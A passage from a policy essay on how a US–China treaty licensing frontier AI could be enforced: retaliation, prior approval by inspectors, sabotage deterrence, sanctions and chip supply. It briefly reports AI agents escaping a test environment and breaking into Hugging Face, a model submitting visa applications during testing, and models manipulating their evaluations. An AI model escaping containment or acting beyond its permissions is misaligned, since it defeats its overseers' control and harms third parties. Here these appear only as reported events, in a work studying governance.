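Article XII allows a state to act by itself as a last resort. If there is credible evidence of forbidden work towards superintelligence, any party may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Outside emergencies, it should first try restrictions on trade or assets, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but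 the United States or China could block a finding that its own action had gone too far.

If the American developer carried on, China could restrict trade and then, in theory, disable a data centre on American soil. China could put little trust in the promise not to retaliate, because a government that had just denied any violation would be unlikely to agree that an attack on its territory was necessary and measured. The United States would have the same worry about acting against a Chinese developer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and they hope that leaders who understood the danger would want to act.

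The draft does help the rival get evidence. The United States and China may each run their own verification, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns. A founder could stop the Council from declaring a violation, but it would have more trouble keeping the evidence from its rival, the one country able to act on it.

The draft is less helpful to an injured founder that wants to be free of its obligations. Under Article XV, a state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This is a sensible barrier to leaving, but if the United States cheated, China could leave only by giving up the hardware it needed to catch up. China would do better to stay and rely on the general law of suspension, provided the final treaty did not exclude it.

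### Refusing permission beforehand

The same two governments have much more power before a run begins. Under Article IV, American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility must approve in writing any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and either side may withhold approval or demand changes. China would need American consent to punish a completed violation, but it could prevent a run from starting lawfully by withholding its own approval.

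Under an ordinary licence, the developer may work until somebody revokes it, so delay and disagreement favour the developer. A licensing regime could instead require fresh approval from both sides for every large run, so that delay or disagreement would hold up the run. Licences could also expire after a few months unless both governments renewed them. In most cases, either government could then end a licence by refusing to renew it, without having to get it revoked.

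Prior approval would also make evidence easier to collect. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres could make an unapproved run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. Deciding whether somebody had broken a rule would then mean checking whether the run had two signatures.

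A Chinese inspector's refusal to sign would not physically stop an American developer from starting. Hathaway and Shapiro point out that withholding permission works only if the party denied it respects the decision, as when a port forbids an unsafe tanker to sail but the crew can leave anyway. If Washington told its developer to start without the signature, the inspector could only report it. But the American government would then be breaking the treaty openly, which is politically harder than denying a secret breach and harder to explain to allies.

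Refusal would also give each side a mild penalty to use later. After a violation by an American developer, China's inspectors could reject the next American applications until the developer deleted the forbidden model. The United States could do the same to Chinese developers. This penalty would slow AI development, so it would avoid the main objection to releasing the injured power from its limits, which is that doing so would speed development up. It also depends much less on which country has more chips.

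The weak point is that Article IV does not say what reasons an inspector must have for refusing, so a government could abuse the power by turning down a rival's best projects for commercial advantage. The rival would refuse in return, and soon nobody could train anything. MIRI might accept that outcome, since it wants a halt, but a regime meant to let licensed companies keep working would break down.

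Agreed tests would reduce the opportunity for abuse. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in a model's dangerous biological abilities or increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate its evaluations. When the signs appeared, developers would slow or pause specified work. Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, thinks this could work without trust if cheating were easy enough to detect and had consequences serious enough to deter it. Somebody would still have to decide that a sign had appeared, but with inspectors from both countries in the building, either side could act on its own judgment by refusing the next approval.

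Scher and colleagues mention, but do not adopt, a more drastic version. Manufacturers could fit new AI chips with locks that needed regular approval from several countries. If a state left the agreement, its chips would shut down, making revocation nearly automatic. Either superpower seems unlikely to give the other the power to shut down its data centres, at least before some frightening accident.

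### Certifying countries instead of developers

Two years before the MIRI draft, Trager and colleagues proposed a certification scheme that would punish violations with bans on chip exports and on imports made with AI. In Hathaway and Shapiro's terms, this penalty is different in kind from the offence and involves states that the violation did not directly harm. States may have to enforce the bans to be certified themselves.

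The scheme has one clear advantage over the MIRI draft. Trager and colleagues want the organisation's board to include states with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society. If the founding treaty gave nobody a veto, such a board could withdraw a superpower's certificate despite its objections. The penalty would fall on trade, so the injured rival would not have to abandon its own safety limits.

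An American violation would test the coalition severely. Its members would have to stop buying goods designed with American models and persuade chip suppliers to give up their largest customers. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could begin and let others join later. But without the United States, a small group would have little to withhold from it, and one that included China would look like a Chinese alliance.

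A coalition against a Chinese violation would be easier to assemble. The United States would only have to continue its present chip restrictions in the organisation's name, and some of its allies would probably join. But because those restrictions are already in place, Beijing might see little difference between losing its certificate and how it is treated now, and would ask why it should submit to rules that are enforced most strictly when Washington wants them to be.

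The coalition argument is most hopeful if both superpowers belong to the regime. Each would have a strong interest in seeing the other punished, and the other members could follow whichever one was in the right. The argument fails if the two superpowers overlook each other's violations, which might suit them both if each had a developer to protect.

### The threat of sabotage

Some writers expect deterrence between the superpowers even without a treaty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, in which each country keeps its AI development modest because rivals threaten to interfere with anything more dangerous. The interference might begin with cyberattacks and, in an extreme case, extend to destroying data centres. Allied saboteurs attacked Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War, and American and Israeli cyberattacks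 later damaged Iran's.

The idea avoids the problem of the blocked finding, since nobody has to vote. It also punishes the dangerous project directly and spares exporters and consumers. But Barnett and Scher are unsure how likely or stable such a regime would be, and they list demanding conditions. Each side must know which activities would provoke sabotage, see what the other is doing, and be able to respond before the other can finish. If a small amount of further training could make an existing model dangerous, a rival might get no warning.

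Deterrence also requires a laboratory to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and thieves, yet open enough for a foreign government to watch it and interfere. No company would aim for that level of protection, and a national champion's government would presumably help it become more secure, weakening the deterrent with each improvement.

Sabotage is poorly suited to punishing most breaches of licensing rules. China might risk it to stop an American project that it believed would end its nuclear deterrent, and the United States might do the same to China. Neither would bomb a data centre because a developer had skipped a safety test. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war under such a regime as high, and both superpowers have nuclear weapons, which Iran and wartime Germany did not.

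### Whether fear could replace enforcement

A different argument holds that the superpowers would hardly need enforcement if they understood the danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the claim that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argues that a country racing to build it would therefore invite an attack from its rivals. The country might also lose control of the system, or a handful of people might use it to take over the state. Rational governments should therefore prefer that nobody race.

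They describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to list the two countries' payoffs in reverse order, but this reading matches their explanation.) Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do best by racing, whatever it expected from the other.

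With these numbers, each side needs little trust in the other to prefer restraint. If *t* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*t* on average and racing is worth 2*t* + (1 − *t*), so restraint is better whenever *t* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Inspections could be far from perfect and still reassure both sides enough. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough".

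The result is sensitive to the reward for racing alone. If that reward were 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would cooperate. At 12, racing would be better however much the sides trusted each other, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that even the winner of a race would be badly off.

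Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which a state might not hold back. The United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, because the 10 per cent risk of losing control is lower than the 20 per cent risk of China building it. A verified agreement could change that decision by lowering the 20 per cent, but restraint would then depend in good part on inspections as well as fear.

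Fear also weakens the threat on which reciprocal enforcement depends. With the original numbers, a country whose rival is cheating gains only 1 by joining the race (*f* = 1 in the earlier notation), so even a small offsetting loss would be enough to stop it from responding. Two frightened superpowers would be less likely to cheat, but if one did, the other would have little desire to carry out its threat.

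The argument applies to only part of what a licensing regime would cover. Katzke and Futerman limit it to superintelligence, and they doubt that arms control could succeed for AI in general because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. A Chinese developer that concealed a failed safety test, or an American one that trained a somewhat larger model than its licence allowed, might not frighten anyone into restraint. Even for superintelligence, leaders have yet to express the shared fear publicly, and Trump's emphasis on beating China suggests that he values winning the race at well over 2.

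## The case that only a champion's own government can punish it

A foreign power can threaten a developer from outside, but the developer's home government can send police to its offices, freeze its bank accounts and cut the electricity to its data centres. Some people therefore think an AI treaty should bind governments and leave each one to discipline its own developers. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries rests on the same idea.

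### From a treaty duty to a court order

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, describes how strong a national regulator might be. The regulator would license models above a certain size and could stop a training run, permanently withdraw a licence or prosecute individuals. In an extreme case, it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

For a government to punish its own champion under the treaty, it would have to ratify the treaty, and its legislature would have to turn the treaty's duties into domestic law. The regulator could then revoke the developer's licence, and the developer could challenge the revocation in court. If the regulator did nothing, legislators could hold hearings and injured parties could sue. Rival firms that had paid to follow the rules would have a motive to report a firm that hadn't followed them.

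The case is attractive because a home government can raise all three terms on the left of the earlier formula, *p* × *q* × *L* > *G*. It can demand records, which raises the chance of a finding (*p*). It doesn't need thirty other countries to act on the finding (*q*), and it can shut down the whole business (*L*). Since the government has enough power to punish the champion, the outcome depends on whether it wants to.

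An international ruling may have no force in American courts unless Congress passes a law to carry it out. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the authorities had not told of their right to consular help. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that the ruling did not bind American courts because Congress had passed no such law, and Texas executed José Medellín a few months later. Congress did pass a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that law lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention does not give its members. A similar clause in an AI statute would let a President shield a champion from inspection without breaking American law.

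### Why a leading state might bind itself

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offers a reason for a superpower to write a strict law anyway. *After Victory* (2001), his study of the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, observes that a victorious state has more power than it is likely to have later, and that other states fear it will dominate or abandon them. By accepting limits on its own conduct, the leading state persuades them to join an order that suits it. It then has less need to coerce them, and it keeps some of its advantages after its lead has shrunk.

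On these grounds, an American government might accept licensing if it expected China to catch up, so as to lock in the rules while it could still shape them. It would have much less reason to if it expected its lead to grow. The leading states Ikenberry describes were also mostly reassuring weaker partners, whereas Washington and Beijing would be restraining themselves in front of their main rival. Nor were the limits ever very tight, since after 1945 the United States kept a veto in the Security Council and enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block major decisions. Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves more believably than other states, because outsiders can watch their decisions and lobby over them. On that view, other states would be less likely to believe Beijing's promise than Washington's, even if Beijing was sincere.

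In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons argues that once a country ratifies a treaty, the treaty changes the government's agenda, gives people a law to cite in court, and gives campaigners a promise to hold their rulers to. None of this requires a foreign state to punish anybody. She finds the strongest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where people have both a reason to organise and some chance of winning.

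Human rights treaties add little in stable democracies, where citizens already have most of the rights, but a treaty on frontier AI could add a great deal in the United States, where federal law has few rules on it. China is the harder case, because a lawsuit or campaign against a favoured company will get nowhere unless the Communist Party allows it. In both countries, a secret training run may also injure nobody who could sue until the model does some damage, whereas a prisoner knows that the police have beaten him.

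### What American authorities have done

OpenAI's agents did do some damage in July 2026, when they escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI answers that it has strengthened its safeguards and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. If the problem is that common, rival firms may be less eager to press for enforcement than the theory supposes, since they could be sued next.

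The complaint also suggests that even a company's home authority isn't guaranteed access to evidence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas largely with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

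Other states had sued OpenAI earlier, Florida in June and eight more in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that those suits are mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, including children.

Three states have also passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, as Mills (2026) notes in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for a first violation would be less than 0.2 per cent of a developer's annual revenue. Illinois will require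 yearly independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws requires developers to get approval before training a model.

The federal government has preferred voluntary measures to binding ones. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to show their most capable models to security agencies before release, but it gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The accord that Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX is also voluntary. Its four commitments had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out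 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord could become stronger. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force, and an audit is the sort of evidence a licensing regulator would need. For now, though, frontier developers have no federal licence that an official could revoke.

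### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government has nevertheless punished Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI developers, quite severely. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later his department ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the appeal court's opinion.

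The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal judge in California struck down one decision as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeal court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and in late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

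Washington's dispute with Anthropic counts against the idea that the government would protect any leading American developer from anything. It was willing to hurt one during a race with China, and Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after losing the appeal. But the penalty was limited. Anthropic lost a customer but could still train models and sell them to others. It had also insisted on more restrictions than the government wanted, which is nearly the opposite of what a licensing regime would punish.

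When one of Anthropic's models misbehaved, the government's response was mild. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, a model under test had submitted visa applications, and that this prompted the first action of the administration's AI task force. The task force told laboratories to report such incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

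The litigation shows how courts might treat a revocation. Anthropic waited more than five months for the first judgment, and the two courts reached opposite conclusions. A developer that lost its licence would surely sue too. If a judge suspended the revocation during the case, the developer could finish the forbidden model before a court decided whether the revocation was lawful.

### What Chinese authorities have done

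The Chinese government has acted faster and more harshly against its own companies. On 3 November 2020, the Shanghai stock exchange halted the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history, raising some $34 billion. Ma had criticised China's financial regulators in a public speech ten days before the halt. The authorities gave regulatory reasons, and Ant's lending did carry risks, but few observers thought the speech was irrelevant.

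The ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York in June 2021. Within days, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, opened an investigation, stopped the company from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. In July 2022 it fined Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws. The fine was between 4 and 5 per cent of Didi's 2021 revenue, more than twenty times the maximum share that New York State could fine a company for a first violation. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023. This is the nearest either superpower has come to suspending a champion's licence, and Didi obeyed, even giving up its New York listing.

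Chinese regulators have also acted against AI developers, though over lesser matters. Mills reports that in 2026 the internet regulator penalised two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking rules on labelling AI-generated content. In a wider campaign against AI misuse, the regulator dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, and it reported that ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had tightened their review of training data and output, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator can evidently get all the large developers to respond at once. But the campaign targeted false information, impersonation, vulgar or violent content and harm to minors, and a company can fix those problems without falling behind in the AI race.

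The most drastic case is Manus, an AI agent developer whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. China ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds, and in August 2026 Manus announced that it would become independent again, as ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) recounts. A government that can undo an American company's purchase of a firm based in Singapore could presumably close a laboratory in Beijing. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) attributes the order to China's wish to keep AI talent and intellectual property away from American firms. Beijing thus disrupted a developer's business to strengthen its own side in the AI race, and the same motive would make it protect a champion from a treaty.

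### When the duty comes from a treaty

Both governments have penalized companies they would normally protect, but for their own reasons and not at the request of an international body. These cases are weak evidence of how either government would respond to such a request, because no international body has the authority over AI developers to make one. Congress has repealed laws after the United States lost trade cases, but closing a company would be a more drastic step.

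Bribery is a closer comparison. Under the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, each member makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials and prosecutes its own companies for it. The convention forbids prosecutors to consider the national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the accused. But in 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. BAE was Britain's largest arms manufacturer. Other members criticised Britain, which passed a much stricter bribery law in 2010. That year BAE pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring to mislead the US government, partly about its anti-bribery controls, and paid $400 million.

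The United States had enforced its own bribery law for decades, often against American companies. In February 2025 Trump paused enforcement, arguing that it put those companies at a disadvantage abroad. Prosecutors resumed in June under narrower guidelines. The United States can keep a treaty duty to punish its own firms, and it kept this one for a long time. But it paused enforcement because of an argument that people already make about AI every day.

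### Regulators who share the government's aims

The obvious objection is that a regulator can hardly be independent when the developer serves the state's purposes. In China, the regulator and the developer both answer to the Party. Local officials may be even less independent, because a successful laboratory brings their city investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, officials in the industrial province of Hebei under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspectors.

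The United States is less different than one might hope. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the federal AI task force, and his agencies have an obvious interest in using the models. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. State attorneys general are much more independent of the White House, since voters elect most of them, and they have brought the toughest cases. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could bar states from regulating AI altogether.

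A regulator's independence may matter less than its competence. China's civil nuclear regulators sit inside Party-led ministries, and by most accounts they do their job well, with international inspectors visiting some of the plants. The comparison is limited, since China gains nothing from an unsafe reactor but might gain a good deal from an unlicensed model.

A better reply is that a government which wants the treaty to last has its own reason to act. Let *V* be the value it places on the treaty, *d* the amount by which shielding the champion would raise the chance of the treaty's collapse, and *H* the harm to the government from punishing the champion. It punishes if

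*d* × *V* > *H*.

Suppose *V* is 100 and *H* is 20. If the rival superpower has good evidence of the violation and will probably leave the treaty over it, *d* might be 0.3, and the government does better to punish the developer (30 against 20). If the breach would probably stay secret, *d* might be 0.05, and the government does better to shield the developer (5 against 20). These numbers are invented to illustrate that enforcement at home still depends on somebody abroad who can detect a breach and make the government worse off for hiding it.

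*H* depends on how a country's industry is organised. A country with several frontier developers can spare one, so its *H* is low. If the government has gathered its best people and chips into a single national project, *H* could exceed any value it places on the treaty. A licensing regime that allows only a few developers would push countries towards this concentration, and so make its own penalties harder to carry out.

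## Whether the United States or China could absorb the penalties

When a home government shields its champion, other countries can still refuse to sell it chips, rent it computers or buy its services. These penalties fail if the target can do without this trade for longer than the other countries are willing to withhold it. Chinese companies have lived with American technology bans since 2018, so there is evidence about how they cope. Nobody has imposed comparable penalties on the United States, so any judgement about their effect has to start from what other countries make that American developers need.

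### What the sanctions statistics count

Most of the figures in this debate come from a project led by the economist Gary Hufbauer. The third edition of its main book, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007), draws on 174 case studies. The researchers gave each episode two scores out of four, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied them and counted 9 or more as a success. An episode therefore counts as a success if the target largely gave way and the sanctions helped substantially (3 × 3), but not if the target gave way completely and the sanctions played little part (4 × 2).

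About a third of the episodes count as successes. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer gives the same share for 224 episodes and calls his standards "tolerant". Sanctions achieved about half of the modest changes they sought, such as a prisoner's release, but no more than about three in ten of the larger ones. A government that considers an AI project vital would surely regard stopping it as a large concession. In most cases, the sanctioning country's economy was also many times bigger than the target's, which would not be true of any sanctions against the United States or China.

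The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases and accepted only 5. According to Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he concluded that force had settled 18 of them and that the target had never given in in another 8. He rejected the rest as ordinary trade disputes or as too unclear to judge. His recount lowers the success rate from 34 per cent to about 4 per cent.

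Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, objected that sanctions can contribute to a result without producing it alone, and Pape answered her in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They disagree largely about how much credit sanctions deserve when a country uses several kinds of pressure at once. An AI regime could combine penalties with diplomacy but would have no army, so the 18 cases decided by force give no reason to expect its penalties to work. But Pape's test is stricter than the regime would need, because its members would hardly care whether the penalty or the diplomacy had persuaded a developer to stop.

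Both counts mostly cover imposed sanctions, so they largely leave out governments that gave up a plan because they feared a penalty. Those cases may be the policy's best results. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to build a nuclear weapon. Eighty depend on the United States and drop the idea because they fear its sanctions. The other 20 go ahead, and sanctions stop 2 of them. Counting only the 20 sanctioned governments gives a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy prevented 82 programmes.

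Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked for this hidden effect by comparing countries' behaviour before and after the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law. He used worldwide data from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear weapons programmes. After the change, countries that relied on the United States for trade and security became less likely to start a programme. The countries that still tried were insulated and inward-looking, and sanctions seldom stopped them. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds that the threat of sanctions can halt an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk, as Taiwan had.

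It is hard to be certain that the threat caused this, because states under American protection also had less need of a bomb. But that was already true before the late 1970s, so it does not easily explain the change over time.

The superpowers resemble the countries that went ahead more than those that held back. China does not rely on the United States for its security, and the United States does not rely on any other country for its own. China trades heavily with the countries that might punish it, so fear of a penalty could still keep it from backing a forbidden project in the first place. But a regime revokes a licence after the developer has broken the rules, when the project is usually already running, and Miller found sanctions weakest against projects already under way.

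### ZTE and Huawei

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment with large state shareholders, nearly collapsed after losing its American suppliers. It had pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE's phones used processors from Qualcomm and software from Google, and its network equipment also used American parts. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased.

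Four days later Trump wrote that he and Xi were working to get the company back into business, because China had lost too many jobs. The two countries were in the middle of trade talks. In June ZTE agreed to pay a further $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the Commerce Department. Washington lifted the ban in July, over the objections of many senators.

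China could not absorb the ban on ZTE. Xi had to ask Trump for relief, and ZTE accepted terms that few companies would take from a foreign government. The American government lifted the ban while it was working, for reasons that had little to do with ZTE's conduct. An international body could not have made that bargain, although its members could have secretly made similar ones.

Huawei, which makes similar products but is much larger, had more time to build up stocks. Washington restricted American sales to it in May 2019, then eased the restrictions with temporary licences. A year later it closed the biggest gap by extending the rules to chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured Huawei's best chips, stopped delivering them in September 2020, sixteen months after the first restrictions.

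| Revenue in billions of yuan | ZTE | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 109 | 604 |
| 2018 | 86 | 721 |
| 2019 | 91 | 859 |
| 2020 | 101 | 891 |
| 2021 | 115 | 637 |
| 2022 | 123 | 642 |
| 2023 | 124 | 704 |
| 2024 | 121 | 862 |

ZTE's revenue fell by about a fifth in 2018 and passed its previous level in 2021. Huawei kept growing until its chip stocks ran down, and then its revenue fell 29 per cent in one year. Part of that fall came from selling Honor, its cheaper phone brand, which could not get chips while Huawei owned it. By 2024 Huawei's revenue was within about 3 per cent of its peak.

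The companies differed mainly in what they could replace and how soon. ZTE designed some chips but could not replace Qualcomm's processors or Google's software within weeks. Huawei already had a strong chip-design business but no factory, and it did not sell a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, until August 2023. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said that year that the company had replaced 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards. It also wrote its own operating system, which worked well enough in China but not abroad, where customers wanted Google's apps. Huawei's foreign phone business never returned to its former size. China accounted for about 52 per cent of the company's revenue in 2018 and 71 per cent in 2024.

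A return to its old revenue does not mean Huawei escaped harm. If the company had grown by only 5 per cent a year after 2020, its 2024 revenue would have been about a quarter higher. But the ban did not break Huawei, and it gave China a strong reason to develop the industries it lacked. ZTE could regain its suppliers by paying and submitting to inspection, whereas Washington never offered Huawei a clear set of steps that would end the restrictions, so Huawei had nothing to gain by complying. Its recovery is therefore good evidence that a penalty can be absorbed, but rather poor evidence about whether a penalty with a way out would have changed its behaviour.

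### Chips for Chinese developers

AI developers depend above all on processors, and the United States has restricted China's access to the best ones since October 2022. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the quantity exported was very small. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), sales of the H200 and related products then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, after which Nvidia stopped shipping them without saying why.

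Chinese developers want more Nvidia chips than Bessent's remark about a shortage of Chinese orders suggests. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial mainland market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. They would have been unlikely to do so if Chinese chips could meet their needs.

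The Chinese government is thus imposing on its developers part of the loss that a licensing regime would threaten. It seems willing to accept a few years of scarce computing power to depend less on the United States. But it still allows some foreign chips in, so it would lose something if the supply ended. Several big internet companies have each received about 10,000 H200s, and in July officials reportedly planned to allow up to 200,000 in all for training, while pressing companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors.

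Chinese manufacturers have filled much of the gap in China's AI chip market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, from Tom's Hardware, cites analysts who think local products could take nearly all of the market. Market share is a poor measure of these manufacturers' strength, because Washington and Beijing have between them kept the main competitor out.

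The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker. Its newest performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output would have the same processing power as 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's the same as 23 million. Huawei would therefore make less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6 per cent allowing for error in the estimates. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will probably still be about four years behind in 2030.

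The main obstacle for the moment is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Of the 1.5 million chips, Epoch AI expects about 430,000 to use Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled or memory smuggled in during 2025, and another 80,000 to use newly smuggled stacks. A third of this year's production would therefore depend on foreign memory, and the stockpile will probably be gone by the end of the year. Subsidies can cover the higher price of a Chinese chip, but they can't fix this shortage, because nobody in China can yet make the memory in quantity. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output might stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

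Stricter enforcement against the smuggling of memory chips would hurt China fairly soon. So would restricting spare parts and servicing for the foreign machines in Chinese chip factories, which are hard to replace. These are probably the strongest penalties outsiders have left to use against a Chinese developer, because Washington already withholds Nvidia's best chips.

That existing ban also weakens the promise of relief. Miller (2019) advised the American government to give prompt and meaningful relief to countries that accept a nuclear bargain, even if that sometimes meant lifting sanctions imposed over other disputes. Washington restricts chip sales to China largely because it fears China's military and wants to keep its lead, so a Chinese developer that deleted a forbidden model probably still could not buy Nvidia's best chips.

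### Why a chip shortage leaves Chinese models only months behind

The shortage has set Chinese developers back less than the production figures might suggest. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private-test figure may be more reliable, because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

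Closed and open models are only rough stand-ins for American and Chinese ones, and American companies keep some of their strongest systems unreleased, so the real gap may be larger. Still, China's models are only months behind, even though it makes perhaps a twenty-fifth of the computing power.

This is partly because new methods spread quickly through papers and departing employees. Chinese developers have also rented restricted chips in other countries, and American officials accuse them of copying abilities from American models by training on those models' answers. A large AI company uses most of its chips to serve users or run experiments, so a country can be very short of computing power overall and still have enough for a few ambitious training runs.

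A rough calculation makes the last point clearer. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper. Suppose a Chinese developer assembled Huawei chips worth 100,000 H100s and got 30 per cent of that rate out of them. In 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) it would perform

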